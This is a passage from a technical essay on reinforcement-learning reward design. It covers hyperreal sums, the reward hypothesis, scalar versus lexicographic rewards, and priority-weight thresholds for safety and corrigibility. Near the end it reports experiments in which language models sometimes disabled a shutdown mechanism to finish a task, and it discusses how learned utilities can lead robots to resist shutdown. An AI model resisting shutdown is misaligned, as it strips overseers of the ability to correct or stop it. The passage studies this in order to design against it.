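Infinite sums of real numbers also stop converging in the usual way. For example, if a robot gets a reward of 1 at every step and γ is 0.9, its discounted rewards ordinarily add up to 10. But each running total (1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on) falls short of 10 by a positive real number, which is larger than ε, so the totals never come within ε of 10. Hammond shows that in his field a sequence of real numbers converges only if it eventually stops changing. This is a serious obstacle to using such numbers as rewards. One can take ordinary limits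 separately for the coefficient of each power of ε, but that amounts to going back to vectors.

### Ord's hyperreal sums

Ord avoids limits altogether. The running totals of an infinite sum form a sequence of real numbers, and every such sequence is already a hyperreal number, so Ord takes that number as the value of the sum. Then 1 + 1 + 1 + … is ω and 2 + 2 + 2 + … is 2ω. The discounted total in the robot example is 10(1 − 0.9^ω), which is infinitesimally less than 10, and one can round it to 10 if the difference doesn't matter.

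Many decision theorists require utilities to be bounded, and many economists discount future welfare, partly because the sums would otherwise be infinite and impossible to compare. Ord uses hyperreal sums to argue that both practices are premature, since they solve a technical problem with infinite options by changing how people rank finite ones. With hyperreal sums, an endless future with one unit of welfare in every period is worth ω, and losing the first period's unit reduces this to ω − 1. Ord concedes that one could make many of the same comparisons by asking which running total grows faster. But one could also replace π with a sequence of rational approximations, and mathematics would be much more cumbersome without a number for it.

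Ord also lists many limitations, one of which is that some sums depend on the choice of ultrafilter. The running totals of 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … are 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3, …, so the sum is (ω + 1)/2 if the ultrafilter contains the set of odd positions and −ω/2 otherwise. Ord accepts only the comparisons that hold for every ultrafilter, which leaves some pairs of options unranked.

There is also no principled reason to stop at ω terms, since ω/2 terms would include every finite position too. The total also depends on the order of addition. The St. Petersburg lottery is worth ω if one adds up its prizes toss by toss, but only about log₂ ω if one goes through the utility levels 1, 2, 3, … in turn, most of which are not prizes. Either way, the lottery is worth more than any of its prizes, which violates countable independence. Finally, the method cannot consistently add up infinite values. A future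 worth ω in every period should be worth ω² in total, but ω² is already the value of a future worth 1, 3, 5, … in successive periods, which is worse in every period.

Any positive real probability of an infinite value, however small, still outweighs every finite value. Ord calls this fanaticism and suspects that the remedy is a limit on how much morality can demand of people, rather than different numbers. The theory also applies only to options with infinitely many finite parts. It doesn't determine the value of a single, indivisible outcome that someone regards as infinitely bad, so an operator who wants to give an injury an infinite negative score still has to choose which infinite negative number to use.

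## What the reward hypothesis assumes

Reinforcement learning researchers normally use real-valued rewards. Richard Sutton offered a general justification for this in 2004, now known as the reward hypothesis, which says that any goal or purpose can be understood as maximising the expected sum of scalar (single real-number) rewards. If this is true, designers never need rewards that are vectors or infinite numbers. John McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Bowling and colleagues point out that if one accepts both this definition and the reward hypothesis, anyone who could build a program that maximises any reward would have succeeded at building artificial intelligence.

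### The theorem behind the hypothesis

Sutton's statement is informal, so Bowling and colleagues first had to define a goal. They define it as a preference relation over lotteries whose outcomes are finite histories, where a history is the sequence of observations and actions that a robot goes through. The goal does not depend on the environment, so an operator may rank histories that are impossible on the streets of a particular town. The environment and the robot's policy together determine the probability of each history. One policy is at least as good as another if, for every length above some threshold, the operator finds the first policy's lottery over histories of that length at least as good as the second's. This definition covers both tasks with a deadline and tasks that never end.

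A reward function assigns a real number to each step, which consists of an observation and the action that follows it. These rewards are *Markov* because they depend only on the latest step. The discount factor may also vary from step to step. In these terms, the reward hypothesis states that for every goal, there is a reward function and a discount factor for which the expected return ranks policies in the same order as the goal does.

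The claim holds only for some goals. Bowling and colleagues proved that expected return can represent a preference over lotteries of histories exactly when the preference satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a fifth axiom about time. The first four axioms give every history a real-valued utility. The designer could turn this utility into rewards by giving the robot, at each step, a reward equal to the resulting change in utility, but such rewards may depend on everything that has happened so far. The fifth axiom requires that adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the gap in preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step. The reward can then depend on the latest step alone. The preference of an operator who compares policies by their expected number of injuries, and breaks ties by their expected number of parcels, satisfies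 this axiom with a factor of 1.

The same operator also satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence. The strict priority violates only continuity, because no mixture of a better outcome with an injury is exactly as good as a safe but less productive round. Letting rewards depend on the whole history does not help, because such rewards still come from a real-valued utility whose average ranks lotteries, and no such utility exists without continuity. Nor does it help if the designer knows more than the robot, because the theorem also covers an operator who hears about injuries that the robot's sensors missed and sets the rewards accordingly.

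Bowling and colleagues do not present the theorem as confirming or refuting the hypothesis. Skalse and Abate reject the hypothesis in *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, where they prove that no scalar Markov reward can express certain multi-objective, risk-averse, and "modal" tasks. The two papers are mathematically consistent, but they leave open the non-mathematical question of whether a preference that violates one of the axioms still counts as a goal. For example, "avoid injuries first, then deliver parcels" is a counterexample to Sutton's statement for someone who considers it a perfectly good purpose, but not for someone who regards continuity as a requirement of rationality.

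Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, list the hypothesis among the field's dogmas, although they admit that a conjecture meant to organise research is hardly a dogma. They argue that a designer who writes down a Markov reward function forces the goal to obey all five axioms, and should ask whether that is appropriate. Their examples are values that people may be unable to compare, which violate completeness, and attitudes to risk that violate independence. The same warning applies to continuity, which a designer accepts, knowingly or not, by assigning any finite penalty to an injury.

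### Reward as a language

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) study the hypothesis by asking what a designer can communicate through rewards. They imagine that Alice has a task in mind and Bob is a learner who maximises whatever reward she gives him. Alice may describe the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of histories, and the rankings may leave some pairs uncompared. For each kind of description, some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can express.

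One of their examples has two situations and two actions, which a delivery robot can illustrate. The robot crosses a river on the way out and again on the way back, and each time it can use the old bridge or the new one. Alice wants it to use a different bridge each way but does not care which comes first. Suppose the reward depends only on the current crossing. If both of the plans Alice wants earn the highest possible return, then each bridge is a best choice on each crossing, so using the same bridge twice also earns the highest return. Such a reward therefore cannot separate the plans she wants from the ones she doesn't.

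This failure is much easier to repair than the failure of strict priority. If the robot's description of its situation includes the bridge it used on the way out, Alice can reward it for using the other one on the way back. Adding to the description doesn't repair the failure of strict priority, because it cannot create a break-even mixture where the operator's preferences have none.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) develops the comparison with language by treating reward numbers as syntax, the form of an expression, and preferences over policies as semantics, its meaning. Two reward functions that rank all policies the same way have the same meaning, just as "Rex chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by Rex" describe the same event. A language may also lack any expression for some meanings. In these terms, a strict priority over continuous risks has a clear meaning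 that scalar rewards cannot express.

Abel and Ho compare eleven such languages for goals, including average reward, rewards with constraints, and temporal logic, which describes the order in which things should happen. They rate lexicographic goals as more expressive than Markov rewards but less suited to dynamic programming, the standard method of finding good policies by working backwards from the values of later situations. They suggest that researchers may have chosen their usual assumptions about how rewards combine partly because they make the values easy to compute. If so, the popularity of scalar reward is weak evidence that it can express every goal, because convenience would also explain it.

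### Is scalar reward enough for intelligence?

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) defend the similarly named "reward-is-enough" hypothesis, according to which all the abilities that make up intelligence serve the single end of collecting as much reward as possible. They explicitly distinguish this from the reward hypothesis, which concerns whether rewards can represent all goals. Their hypothesis is about the abilities that develop in the pursuit of any one goal.

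Silver and colleagues mainly argue that a simple goal requires many abilities if the environment is complex enough. A squirrel that only minimises hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them, and perhaps mislead other squirrels about the hiding places. The game-playing program AlphaZero received a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and while learning to win at Go it discovered new opening sequences and began to play safe when ahead. Silver and colleagues also suggest that the particular reward may matter little. An agent that gets 1 for every round pebble it collects might end up learning about tides, persuading people to help, and founding a company. They conjecture that powerful learning agents in rich environments will in practice become generally intelligent, but they don't guarantee how much experience this would take.

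Silver and colleagues state that the reward is a scalar. They note that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and they treat learning with separate objectives as a specialised problem whose solutions do not usually generalise.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that a scalar reward is a special case, a list with one entry, so methods for lists of any length also cover it, but scalar methods don't cover longer lists. Vamplew and colleagues agree that a scalar reward can be enough for acquiring knowledge, for imitation and for developing a language. But they doubt that it can account for all of human language, because people use language for several conflicting purposes at once, such as persuading someone without losing their trust. They also doubt that an agent can adapt quickly to a new task if it has only observed its current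 reward. An agent that learns about each objective separately can change its behaviour almost as soon as the priorities change.

Vamplew and colleagues draw part of their case from biology. Evolution may select for reproductive success alone, but the animals it produces have many drives. An animal needs to respond to pain immediately but can tolerate hunger for hours or days. They find no plausible candidate for a brain signal that combines all these drives into one objective. They grant that an agent trained on one reward might develop separate internal objectives, as animals did under natural selection, but they think it more practical to build the objectives in from the start.

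Their last objection is about safety, and it would apply even if Silver and colleagues were right about intelligence. They compare the pebble collector to a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine, told to make as many paperclips as possible, enslaves humanity and uses up all available resources. They argue that separate objectives for safety and ethics make it easier to specify what people want, correct mistakes and explain decisions, though they concede that learning with several objectives generally needs more computation. *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2022) gives the example of a robot that explains that it went left because this took only a few seconds longer and halved the chance of hitting someone. A robot that received only the combined reward could not recover this information from it. The critics of Silver and colleagues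 also recall that, after a talk some of them gave in 2015, Sutton told them that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

### Claims about goals and claims about abilities

The representation theorems can settle only the part of this dispute about which goals a scalar can express. Vamplew and colleagues are right that a scalar cannot in general represent lexicographic orderings, though it can in some cases, such as when outcomes are certain and the higher criterion takes only whole-number values. Silver and colleagues are right that a scalar can represent weighted combinations, but no finite weights reproduce a strict priority when lotteries can have arbitrary probabilities.

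Sutton's remark is right when an operator's preferences satisfy all five axioms, because a single reward function then represents them, however many objectives the operator has in mind. Vector rewards can still be useful in that case, but they express no goal that a scalar reward could not. They express more only if the operator's preferences violate one of the axioms, as a strict priority of one objective over another does.

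Vamplew and colleagues also object that weighted sums can miss good compromises. Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for safety and speed. With weights w and 1 − w, the first two policies get 10w and 10(1 − w), and the larger of these is always at least 5. The third always gets 4, so no choice of weights selects the compromise. A scalar reward that isn't a weighted sum can still select it. For example, the designer could wait until the end of each round and reward the robot with the smaller of its two scores, which is 4 for the compromise and 0 for the others.

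Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley accept that a nonlinear formula can solve this problem, but they object to it on practical grounds. The robot gets no feedback until the end of the round, so it learns slowly, and it must keep track of its scores so far to choose well. They add that such a reward does not work for a designer who cares about averages over many rounds. For example, a designer might want to maximise the smaller of the two average scores. Alternating at random between the first two policies gives averages of 5 and 5, which this designer prefers to the compromise, even though the smaller score in every round is 0. The designer is indifferent between the first two policies but prefers a mixture to either one. This violates independence, so the theorem rules out a scalar reward here too, but for a different reason than in the case of strict priority.

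None of this shows that scalar rewards limit an agent's abilities. The hypothesis of Silver and colleagues needs only one suitable reward, such as 1 per pebble, and could be true even if scalar rewards could not express most goals. A scalar reward can also train a program to reason about goals that scalars cannot represent. Suppose a program has to predict which of two lotteries the robot's operator would choose, and gets 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. These rewards are real numbers, but the program has to learn the lexicographic order to maximize them. It can then predict choices based on the operator's strict priority without sharing that priority, since its own goal is only to answer correctly.

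The theorems do not address how animal brains work or how quickly agents learn. They also do not settle the argument about safety, because a scalar or vector reward can represent its designer's preferences perfectly and still be dangerous if those preferences leave out something important.

### The Archimedean trap

Alexander draws a conclusion about abilities from a limit on measurement. He combines a theorem about real numbers with a forecast about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a person.

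The theorem concerns any collection in which some members are "significantly less" than others. Real numbers measure the collection accurately, in Alexander's sense, if there is a fixed gap r > 0 such that x is significantly less than y exactly when x's number is at least r below y's. Suppose a robot surgeon can choose from an endless list of bad procedures, each significantly worse than the one before, but all significantly better than killing the patient. If the penalties measure these differences accurately, each procedure's penalty must exceed the previous one by at least r. After enough steps, a procedure's penalty will exceed the penalty for killing the patient, however large that is, so no accurate measurement exists.

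The proof is sound, but it depends on the fixed gap. Without it, penalties of ½, ¾, ⅞ and so on for the procedures, and 2 for killing the patient, put everything in the right order. Alexander acknowledges that real numbers can sometimes preserve the order, but with "diminishing returns", since the later penalties are almost equal. In Debreu's example, by contrast, no real numbers even preserve the order. Almost equal penalties are correct if each procedure really is only slightly worse than the previous one. But if every step matters at least as much as the first, and killing the patient is still worse than all of them, then the designer's preferences violate continuity, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem already rules out a scalar.

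Alexander anticipates the reply that a very large finite reward is as good as an infinite one. In the example, an agent has two buttons. The red button always gives a reward of 1. The blue button gives an infinite reward, ω, on presses whose number is a power of 2 (the 1st, 2nd, 4th, 8th and so on) and nothing on the others. With infinite rewards, it is always worth pressing blue until the next reward. Suppose ω is replaced with 1,000,000. After 524,288 presses of blue, the next reward takes another 524,288 presses, which is still worthwhile because red would give only 524,288 over the same number of presses. After 1,048,576 presses, the next reward takes another 1,048,576, and pressing red that many times would give more than 1,000,000. From then on, the agent does better to press red.

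That calculation gives later rewards full weight. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent stops pressing blue after 128 presses, because a million units that arrive after 128 more presses are worth about 1.5, while pressing red forever is worth 10. The designer could increase the blue payouts as the waiting times grow. Alexander replies that this only hand-codes the correct choice into the rewards, which would be impractical in an environment too complex for the designer to understand fully.

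Replacing an infinite reward with a finite one therefore changes the goal. Like the finite penalty for injuries, the million sets an exchange rate, this time between the blue payout and the time it takes to reach it. An agent that switches to red is maximising its rewards correctly, so the mistake is the designer's choice of number.

Alexander argues that traditional reinforcement learning will probably not lead to AGI, because a genuine AGI should have no trouble at least understanding and attempting tasks with non-Archimedean rewards, and real-valued rewards cannot express such tasks. The conclusion does not follow, because an agent can learn the necessary skills from other rewards. One of his examples is to write down mathematical theories that are as strong as possible, along with proofs that they are consistent. No real-valued reward accurately measures the strength of theories in his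 sense, but a program could learn much of what the task requires by earning a reward of 1 for every valid proof in ordinary mathematics.

Later progress also makes the forecast look wrong. Developers now use scalar rewards to train language models to carry out long tasks. For example, *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes programs that search for documents to answer questions. In one set of experiments, their reward is a score from 0 to 1 for the answer, plus up to 0.25 for progress in finding the right documents. A fully correct answer therefore always earns more than a completely wrong one. But correctness does not have strict priority, because an answer that scores 0.8 with full marks for the search gets 1.05, while a perfect answer with no marks for the search gets 1.

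As of late 2026, the leading general-purpose systems, whose training includes scalar rewards, can complete long software projects and prove new theorems in research mathematics. They can also discuss the strength of mathematical theories and work out what a strict priority implies for a given choice, so they meet Alexander's test of understanding and attempting such tasks. People can still disagree about whether to call them AGI. Their success does not establish the hypothesis of Silver and colleagues, because they also learn from enormous amounts of human writing.

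Alexander suggests two ways to remove the restriction to real numbers. The first is to use rewards from a larger number system. Power series in an infinitesimal ε, like those Hammond used, could make a patient's death infinitely bad. But every value in that system is smaller than some power of 1/ε, so no reward can exceed every reward in an infinite sequence where each is infinitely larger than the last. Alexander considers the surreal numbers more promising but hesitates to call them practical. The second is to drop numerical rewards and tell the agent which of two actions or histories is better. Many developers of language models collect such comparisons from people, but they often fit a scalar reward to them and train the model to maximise it, which brings back the continuity axiom.

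## When one large weight is enough

A scalar reward can make a program follow a strict priority if the program never has to choose between options that the reward and the priority rank differently. The simplest such reward multiplies the higher criterion by a large number, the priority weight, and adds the lower criterion. No weight is large enough for all lotteries, because any finite weight sets an exchange rate between the two criteria. But a robot that works in one town has a limited set of policies, and perhaps none of them trades a tiny amount of safety for a large number of parcels.

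### The threshold

Suppose the town is a known MDP with finitely many states and actions, and the robot always starts in the same state. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, so there are only finitely many deterministic policies. Let V₁(π) and V₂(π) be the expected returns of policy π on the higher and lower criteria. Let δ be the smallest nonzero difference in V₁ between two deterministic policies, and let R be the difference between the largest and smallest values of V₂.

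Any priority weight w above R/δ ranks the deterministic policies lexicographically. If V₁(π) is greater than V₁(π′), it is greater by at least δ, while V₂(π) falls short of V₂(π′) by at most R. The difference between their weighted scores is therefore

w[V₁(π) − V₁(π′)] + [V₂(π) − V₂(π′)] ≥ wδ − R > 0.

If the policies tie on V₁, the first bracket is zero and V₂ determines the ranking. The designer can implement this score by giving the robot w times the higher-priority reward plus the lower-priority reward at every step, as long as both criteria use the same discount factor.

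For example, suppose the robot can stay in the depot, make its deliveries, or drive around empty. Driving carries a 0.0001 chance of an injury, and each delivery round drops off 50 parcels. Then δ is 0.0001, R is 50, and the weight has to exceed 500,000.

| Policy | Chance of no injury | Parcels | Score with w = 400,000 | Score with w = 600,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the depot | 1 | 0 | 400,000 | 600,000 |
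| Deliver | 0.9999 | 50 | 400,010 | 599,990 |
| Drive empty | 0.9999 | 0 | 399,960 | 599,940 |

With the smaller weight, delivering ranks first, and with the larger one, the ranking is lexicographic. This is consistent with the earlier impossibility proofs, because the chance of injury takes only two values here, and those proofs require uncountably many.

A weight above R/δ also gives the right optimum when the robot may randomise. From a fixed start, the two expected returns of a randomised policy are weighted averages of the returns of deterministic policies, so its score cannot exceed the best deterministic score, and it matches that score only if it mixes policies that tie for the best. A smaller weight may be enough if the designer needs only the right optimum, since only comparisons with the best policy then matter.

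### Randomised policies

The same weight does not rank all randomised policies correctly. Suppose the robot stays in the depot with probability 0.1 and otherwise drives empty. Its chance of avoiding injury is 0.99991, slightly better than the 0.9999 for delivering, so strict priority favours this mixture even though it delivers nothing. But with a weight of 600,000, the mixture scores 599,946 and delivering scores 599,990. The weighted score ranks them correctly only if the probability of staying in the depot is above 5/6. A larger weight lowers this cutoff but never brings it to zero.

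Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that no scalar Markov reward ranks all policies, including randomised ones, lexicographically if at least two of the criteria are non-trivial and neither equivalent nor opposite to each other. A criterion is trivial if all policies tie on it. Two criteria are equivalent if they rank the policies in the same order, and opposite if they rank them in reverse order. If the robot could only stay in the depot or deliver, safety and parcels would be opposite, and the chance of injury alone would determine the ranking. The robot can also drive empty, so the two criteria are not opposite and the theorem applies.

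Skalse and Abate also prove that if any scalar Markov reward reproduces a ranking based on several expected returns, then some weighted sum of the original rewards does too. So if no weighted sum works, no other scalar Markov reward will. Their result concerns rankings of all policies in a given environment, with the states and discount factor fixed.

Skalse and Abate note that if a task is just one deterministic policy, some reward always makes that policy optimal. But they argue that training rarely finds the optimum in a complex environment such as robotics, so a reward also has to rank the suboptimal policies that training might produce.

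The errors are at least limited in size. Suppose the weighted score favours π′ although π is better on the higher criterion. Then w times π's advantage on the higher criterion is at most π′'s advantage on the lower one, which is at most R. The score can therefore misrank two policies only if they differ by R/w or less on the higher criterion. With R = 50 and w = 600,000, R/w is about 0.00008 in the chance of injury. The bound holds in any environment where the lower criterion has a range of R, even if δ is unknown or zero.

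### Criteria with a smallest step

The threshold is easy to calculate when the higher criterion is a count, because δ is then 1. For example, *EvoIdeator* (2026) describes a system that trains a language model to write research proposals. A second model checks each proposal against nine yes-or-no items. Five are primary: grounding in existing work, feasibility, a specific problem, a plan for risks, and a method that can test the claim. The other four cover layout, writing, innovation and length. The reward is supposed to be lexicographic, with the primary items first. If a proposal passes at least four primary items, its reward is the number of primary items it passes. Otherwise, it is the total number of items the proposal passes.

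This reward does not give the primary items strict priority. A proposal that passes all five primary items gets 5, but one that passes three primary and all four secondary items gets 7. If the second proposal is improved so that it also passes a fourth primary item, its reward drops from 7 to 4. The secondary items also don't break ties between proposals that pass all five primary items, since a proposal that passes all nine items still gets 5.

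A correct formula is just as simple. The number of secondary items ranges from 0 to 4, so R is 4. Since δ is 1, any weight above 4 works. With five points for each primary item and one for each secondary item, the two proposals score 25 and 19. These weights rank individual proposals lexicographically, but they would still trade one criterion off against the other when comparing average results over many proposals.

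The faulty reward was still useful for training. After a round of feedback and revision, the trained model's proposals passed an average of about 3.2 of the five primary items, up from about 2.7 before training. *EvoIdeator* presents the second branch of the formula as a way to give the model more feedback early in training. But with averages this low, many proposals must have fallen in that branch, where a secondary item counts as much as a primary one.

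Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses weights for a ranking with five levels. A corrigible AI system is one that lets people correct it and shut it down. Nayebi's assistant should, in order of priority, wait for human approval before acting, keep its off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects, and do its task well. Each level has its own utility, and the assistant maximises their sum with weights α₁ > α₂ > α₃ > α₄ > α₅. The task utility lies between −B and B. The weight for avoiding irreversible effects must satisfy

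α₄ > (2B/|c|) α₅,

where c is a negative score for irreversible effects. The proof works if c is the one closest to zero. The range of the task utility is 2B and the smallest step on the level above is |c|, so this is the threshold R/δ again.

The weights can be fairly small. If B is 1 and |c| is 0.01, α₄ must be more than 200 times α₅. Nayebi's other conditions are that α₃ exceeds α₄/2 + Bα₅ and that α₁ exceeds α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅. The weights 304, 203, 202, 201 and 1 satisfy all of them. Nayebi proves that with such weights, in a single-round game, every optimal assistant waits for approval, tells the truth and avoids irreversible effects before it considers the task.

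Nayebi contrasts this design with methods that merge all norms into one learned score. The weighted sum is also a single score, but the designer sets the margins between levels instead of leaving them to training. The assistant either waits or doesn't, and either lies or doesn't, so scores on these criteria can't differ by only a small amount, and this makes the margins large enough. For irreversible effects, Nayebi assumes the score takes only finitely many values. If it could come arbitrarily close to zero, no α₄ would be large enough.

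### How the weight depends on the environment

A weight that works in one town can fail in another. Suppose the robot moves to a quieter town, where driving carries a 0.0000001 chance of an injury and a round still brings up to 50 parcels. The threshold rises from 500,000 to 500 million. With the old weight of 600,000, the extra risk lowers the robot's score by 0.06 points and the parcels raise it by 50, so the robot drives. It has the same reward function in both towns, but it behaves as if safety had strict priority only in the first.

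The smallest gap also shrinks quickly as the robot gets more options. With 20 crossings and two possible routes at each, the robot has 1,048,576 deterministic policies. If no two are equally safe, some pair must differ by less than one in a million in the chance of injury, and a complete ranking needs a weight above 50 million. With 40 crossings, it needs a weight above 50 trillion. A much smaller weight may be enough to select the best policy, but finding that weight requires knowing how close the other policies come to the best one.

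If the designer has a finite list of towns where the robot might work, the largest of their thresholds is enough for all of them, because raising the weight never spoils a correct ranking of deterministic policies. Abel and colleagues prove that some other tasks have a suitable Markov reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. They conclude that the designer has to know which environment the agent will be in. For strict priority, this problem arises when the list of possible towns is infinite and their gaps come arbitrarily close to zero. Shakerinava and colleagues also expect simpler scalar rewards to suffice only when the environment is known and fixed.

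Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, propose a similar threshold for tasks that end in either a safe or an unsafe state, without discounting. If the ordinary rewards lie between r_min and r_max, the penalty for an unsafe ending should exceed

(r_max − r_min) D/C.

D is the longest expected time any policy takes to finish, so the numerator, like R, limits how much returns can differ. C, like δ, measures the smallest difference between two policies' chances of ending safely. In one of the paper's examples, each step lowers the return by 1, an unsafe state is one step away and the goal is two steps away. The penalty must then exceed 2, or the agent will end its task early in the unsafe state. If random slips make the agent's choice matter less, so that C falls from 1 to 0.02, the penalty given by the formula becomes 50 times larger, even if D stays the same.

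The formula gives a safe penalty, but not always the smallest one. Nangue Tasse and colleagues describe it as an exact boundary, yet in the same example a penalty without the factor D still produced safe policies when C was close to zero. Their definition makes C zero whenever two different policies are equally safe from every state, so the formula does not apply to environments where the lower criterion has ties to break. Using the smallest nonzero gap avoids this problem.

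An enormous penalty can slow learning. Nangue Tasse and colleagues trained an agent to cross a grid with a pool of lava, replacing a quarter of its moves with random ones, and tried penalties of up to 5. The agent fell into the lava more often with small penalties and learned more slowly with large ones. Because D and C are hard to measure in practice, the researchers had the agent set the penalty as it learns, using the difference between its lowest and highest estimated returns. If it keeps entering unsafe states, its estimated returns fall and the penalty grows.

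A program that learns the two criteria separately still needs to know the gaps. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents methods that estimate a value for each action on each criterion. Estimates are never exactly equal, so the program has to treat two actions as tied if their estimates differ by less than some tolerance. To guarantee a lexicographically optimal policy, the tolerance must be smaller than every difference between the true values of two actions, and one generally cannot know these differences in advance.

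### A known environment where no weight works

Even in a single, fully known environment, a sufficient weight may not exist if the robot can adjust its behaviour continuously. Let x be a safety score and y a delivery score, and suppose the attainable pairs (x, y) fill a region with a flat right edge and a curved top. The flat edge is the line x = 1 from (1, 0) to (1, 1). The curved top follows the unit circle centred at (0, 1) from (1, 1) to (0, 2). Strict priority selects (1, 1), which has the highest attainable x and the highest y on the flat edge.

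Each point on the curve has the form (cos θ, 1 + sin θ), where θ is 0 at (1, 1). The weighted score wx + y is highest where tan θ = 1/w, at the point

x = w/√(1 + w²) ≈ 1 − 1/(2w²), y = 1 + 1/√(1 + w²) ≈ 1 + 1/w.

With any finite weight w, the robot therefore gives up about 1/(2w²) of safety, the higher criterion. With a weight of 10, it gives up about 0.005 of safety to gain 0.1 of delivery. With a weight of 1,000, it gives up about 0.0000005 of safety to gain 0.001 of delivery.

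No weight is large enough in the example, because giving up a small amount d of safety near (1, 1) gains about √(2d) of delivery. That is √(2/d) per unit of safety, which grows without limit as d shrinks. In a finite MDP, the attainable pairs form a polygon with deterministic policies at its corners. Moving away from a corner improves the lower-priority criterion by only a limited amount per unit of the higher one lost, so a large enough weight keeps the robot there. In the example, (1, 1) is not a corner, because the curve runs smoothly into the flat edge.

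Shakerinava and colleagues draw a similar region to compare three methods. The lexicographic optimum has the lowest risk, and the penalty method gives a slightly riskier point with a lower cost. A limit on risk can give either point, depending on where the designer sets the limit.

The loss can still be negligible in practice. In the circle example, a weight of about 707 keeps the loss of safety to one in a million. A designer who accepts a loss that small can use a scalar reward, but the robot then follows a very steep trade-off rather than a strict priority.

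### Obeying shutdown instructions

The number of tasks can also raise the threshold. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) consider a robot that should shut down when told to, not shut itself down otherwise, and do its tasks well. They cite experiments in which several language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

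In their model, the robot's utility is the value of its task plus a bonus for following the shutdown instruction. They show that the bonus has to depend on the instruction. A fixed bonus for staying on would make the robot resist shutdown, and a fixed bonus for shutting down would make it shut itself down when nobody had asked. The bonus also has to exceed the most the robot could gain on its task by disobeying. If a task can be worth anything from 0 to 10, a bonus above 10 is enough for one task, but three tasks require a bonus above 30. If there is no limit on the number of tasks, no finite bonus is enough.

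An infinite bonus for obedience would leave the robot unable to choose between tasks, since ∞ + 3 and ∞ + 10 both equal ∞ under the usual rules. Benavoli and colleagues therefore recommend a vector with obedience as its first entry and the total value of the tasks as its second. A finite bonus is enough if the designer can cap the total value at stake. For example, if each task is worth at most 10 and the robot multiplies the value of each successive task by a further 0.9, an endless series of tasks is worth at most 100, so an immediate bonus above 100 outweighs all of them.

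Benavoli and colleagues also warn that a robot may fail to learn such a utility from people's choices. If the data do not record whether the person wanted a shutdown, the robot learns whichever preference is more common. It may then cause its own shutdown if most examples favoured shutting down, or resist shutdown if most favoured staying on. If the data record the instruction but contain too few examples, the robot may obey in some situations and not in others. Benavoli and colleagues consider it more sensible to build in the bonus and have the robot learn only the value of the tasks.

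A finite set of choices cannot show that a criterion such as obedience has strict priority rather than just a very large weight. Suppose the observed choices agree with strict priority. Among the pairs of options that people compared, let δ be the smallest nonzero difference on the higher criterion and R the largest difference on the lower one. Any weight on the higher criterion above R/δ then predicts the same choices. For instance, if an operator refuses a one-in-a-billion risk of injury for one more parcel, the refusal fits both strict priority and a penalty of two billion parcels per injury. To tell these two apart, we would have to offer a risk below one in two billion, and a refusal would then fit a still larger penalty.

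A single choice can count against strict priority, though. If the operator knowingly accepts any additional risk of injury for more parcels, strict priority cannot explain the choice unless it was a mistake. When developers fit a scalar reward to people's comparisons, it may match every comparison in the data and still rank options differently than those people would when the risks are smaller than any in the data. How the trained system treats such risks depends on the form of reward the developers chose.

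### Rounding, delay and risk

Very large weights also cause rounding errors on computers, which usually store real numbers in floating-point form with a fixed number of significant digits. The common 32-bit format keeps about seven decimal digits, so near 500 million it can represent only every 32nd whole number. If the robot's score is 500 million for safety plus the number of parcels, a difference of ten parcels may disappear in rounding. The 64-bit format keeps about 16 digits and has the same problem with weights above about 10¹⁶. Penalizing injuries instead of rewarding safety keeps the scores of harmless policies near zero, where the format is more precise. But the rounding errors return when all the available policies carry some risk.

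Errors in estimating the risk are often much larger than rounding errors. Suppose the true chance of injury is 0.0001 and the robot estimates it from a million rounds. The typical error is about 0.00001, which becomes an error of six parcels when multiplied by a weight of 600,000. The number of parcels can then reliably break ties in risk only when the options differ by more than six parcels.

Discounting makes the weight less effective against distant harm. With a discount factor of 0.99, an injury 1,000 steps from now counts 0.000043 times as much as an immediate one. A penalty of 600,000 parcels shrinks to about 26, so the robot would accept a certain injury at that distance in return for 50 parcels now. A vector reward prevents this trade, but discounting can still affect how the robot compares injuries at different times. If the first entry is the discounted number of injuries, the robot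 prefers a certain injury after 1,000 steps to an immediate 0.0001 chance of one.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) examines how large a penalty has to be when harm follows a mistake only after a delay. An agent that enters an unsafe state stays there and receives −C at every step. Suppose that ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, the environment involves no chance, and an unsafe action leads to an unsafe state within H steps. The agent can collect at most 1 per step before the harm, while a safe action guarantees at least 0 per step forever. With a discount factor γ, the safe action is certain to be better if

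C > 1/γᴴ − 1.

For γ = 0.99, C must exceed about 0.11 if H is 10, about 1.7 if H is 100, and about 23,000 if H is 1,000. The designer therefore needs to know how long harm can take to appear, as well as how large the rewards are.

Nayebi faces a different problem when extending the proof for the five-level assistant to many rounds. Correcting a violation in one round could change the rewards in all later rounds, so the proof requires the immediate gain to exceed the largest possible loss in later rounds. Raising the top weight increases both, because the same weights apply in every round. If the discount factor is at least ½, the possible loss grows at least as fast as the gain, and raising the weight alone never satisfies the condition.

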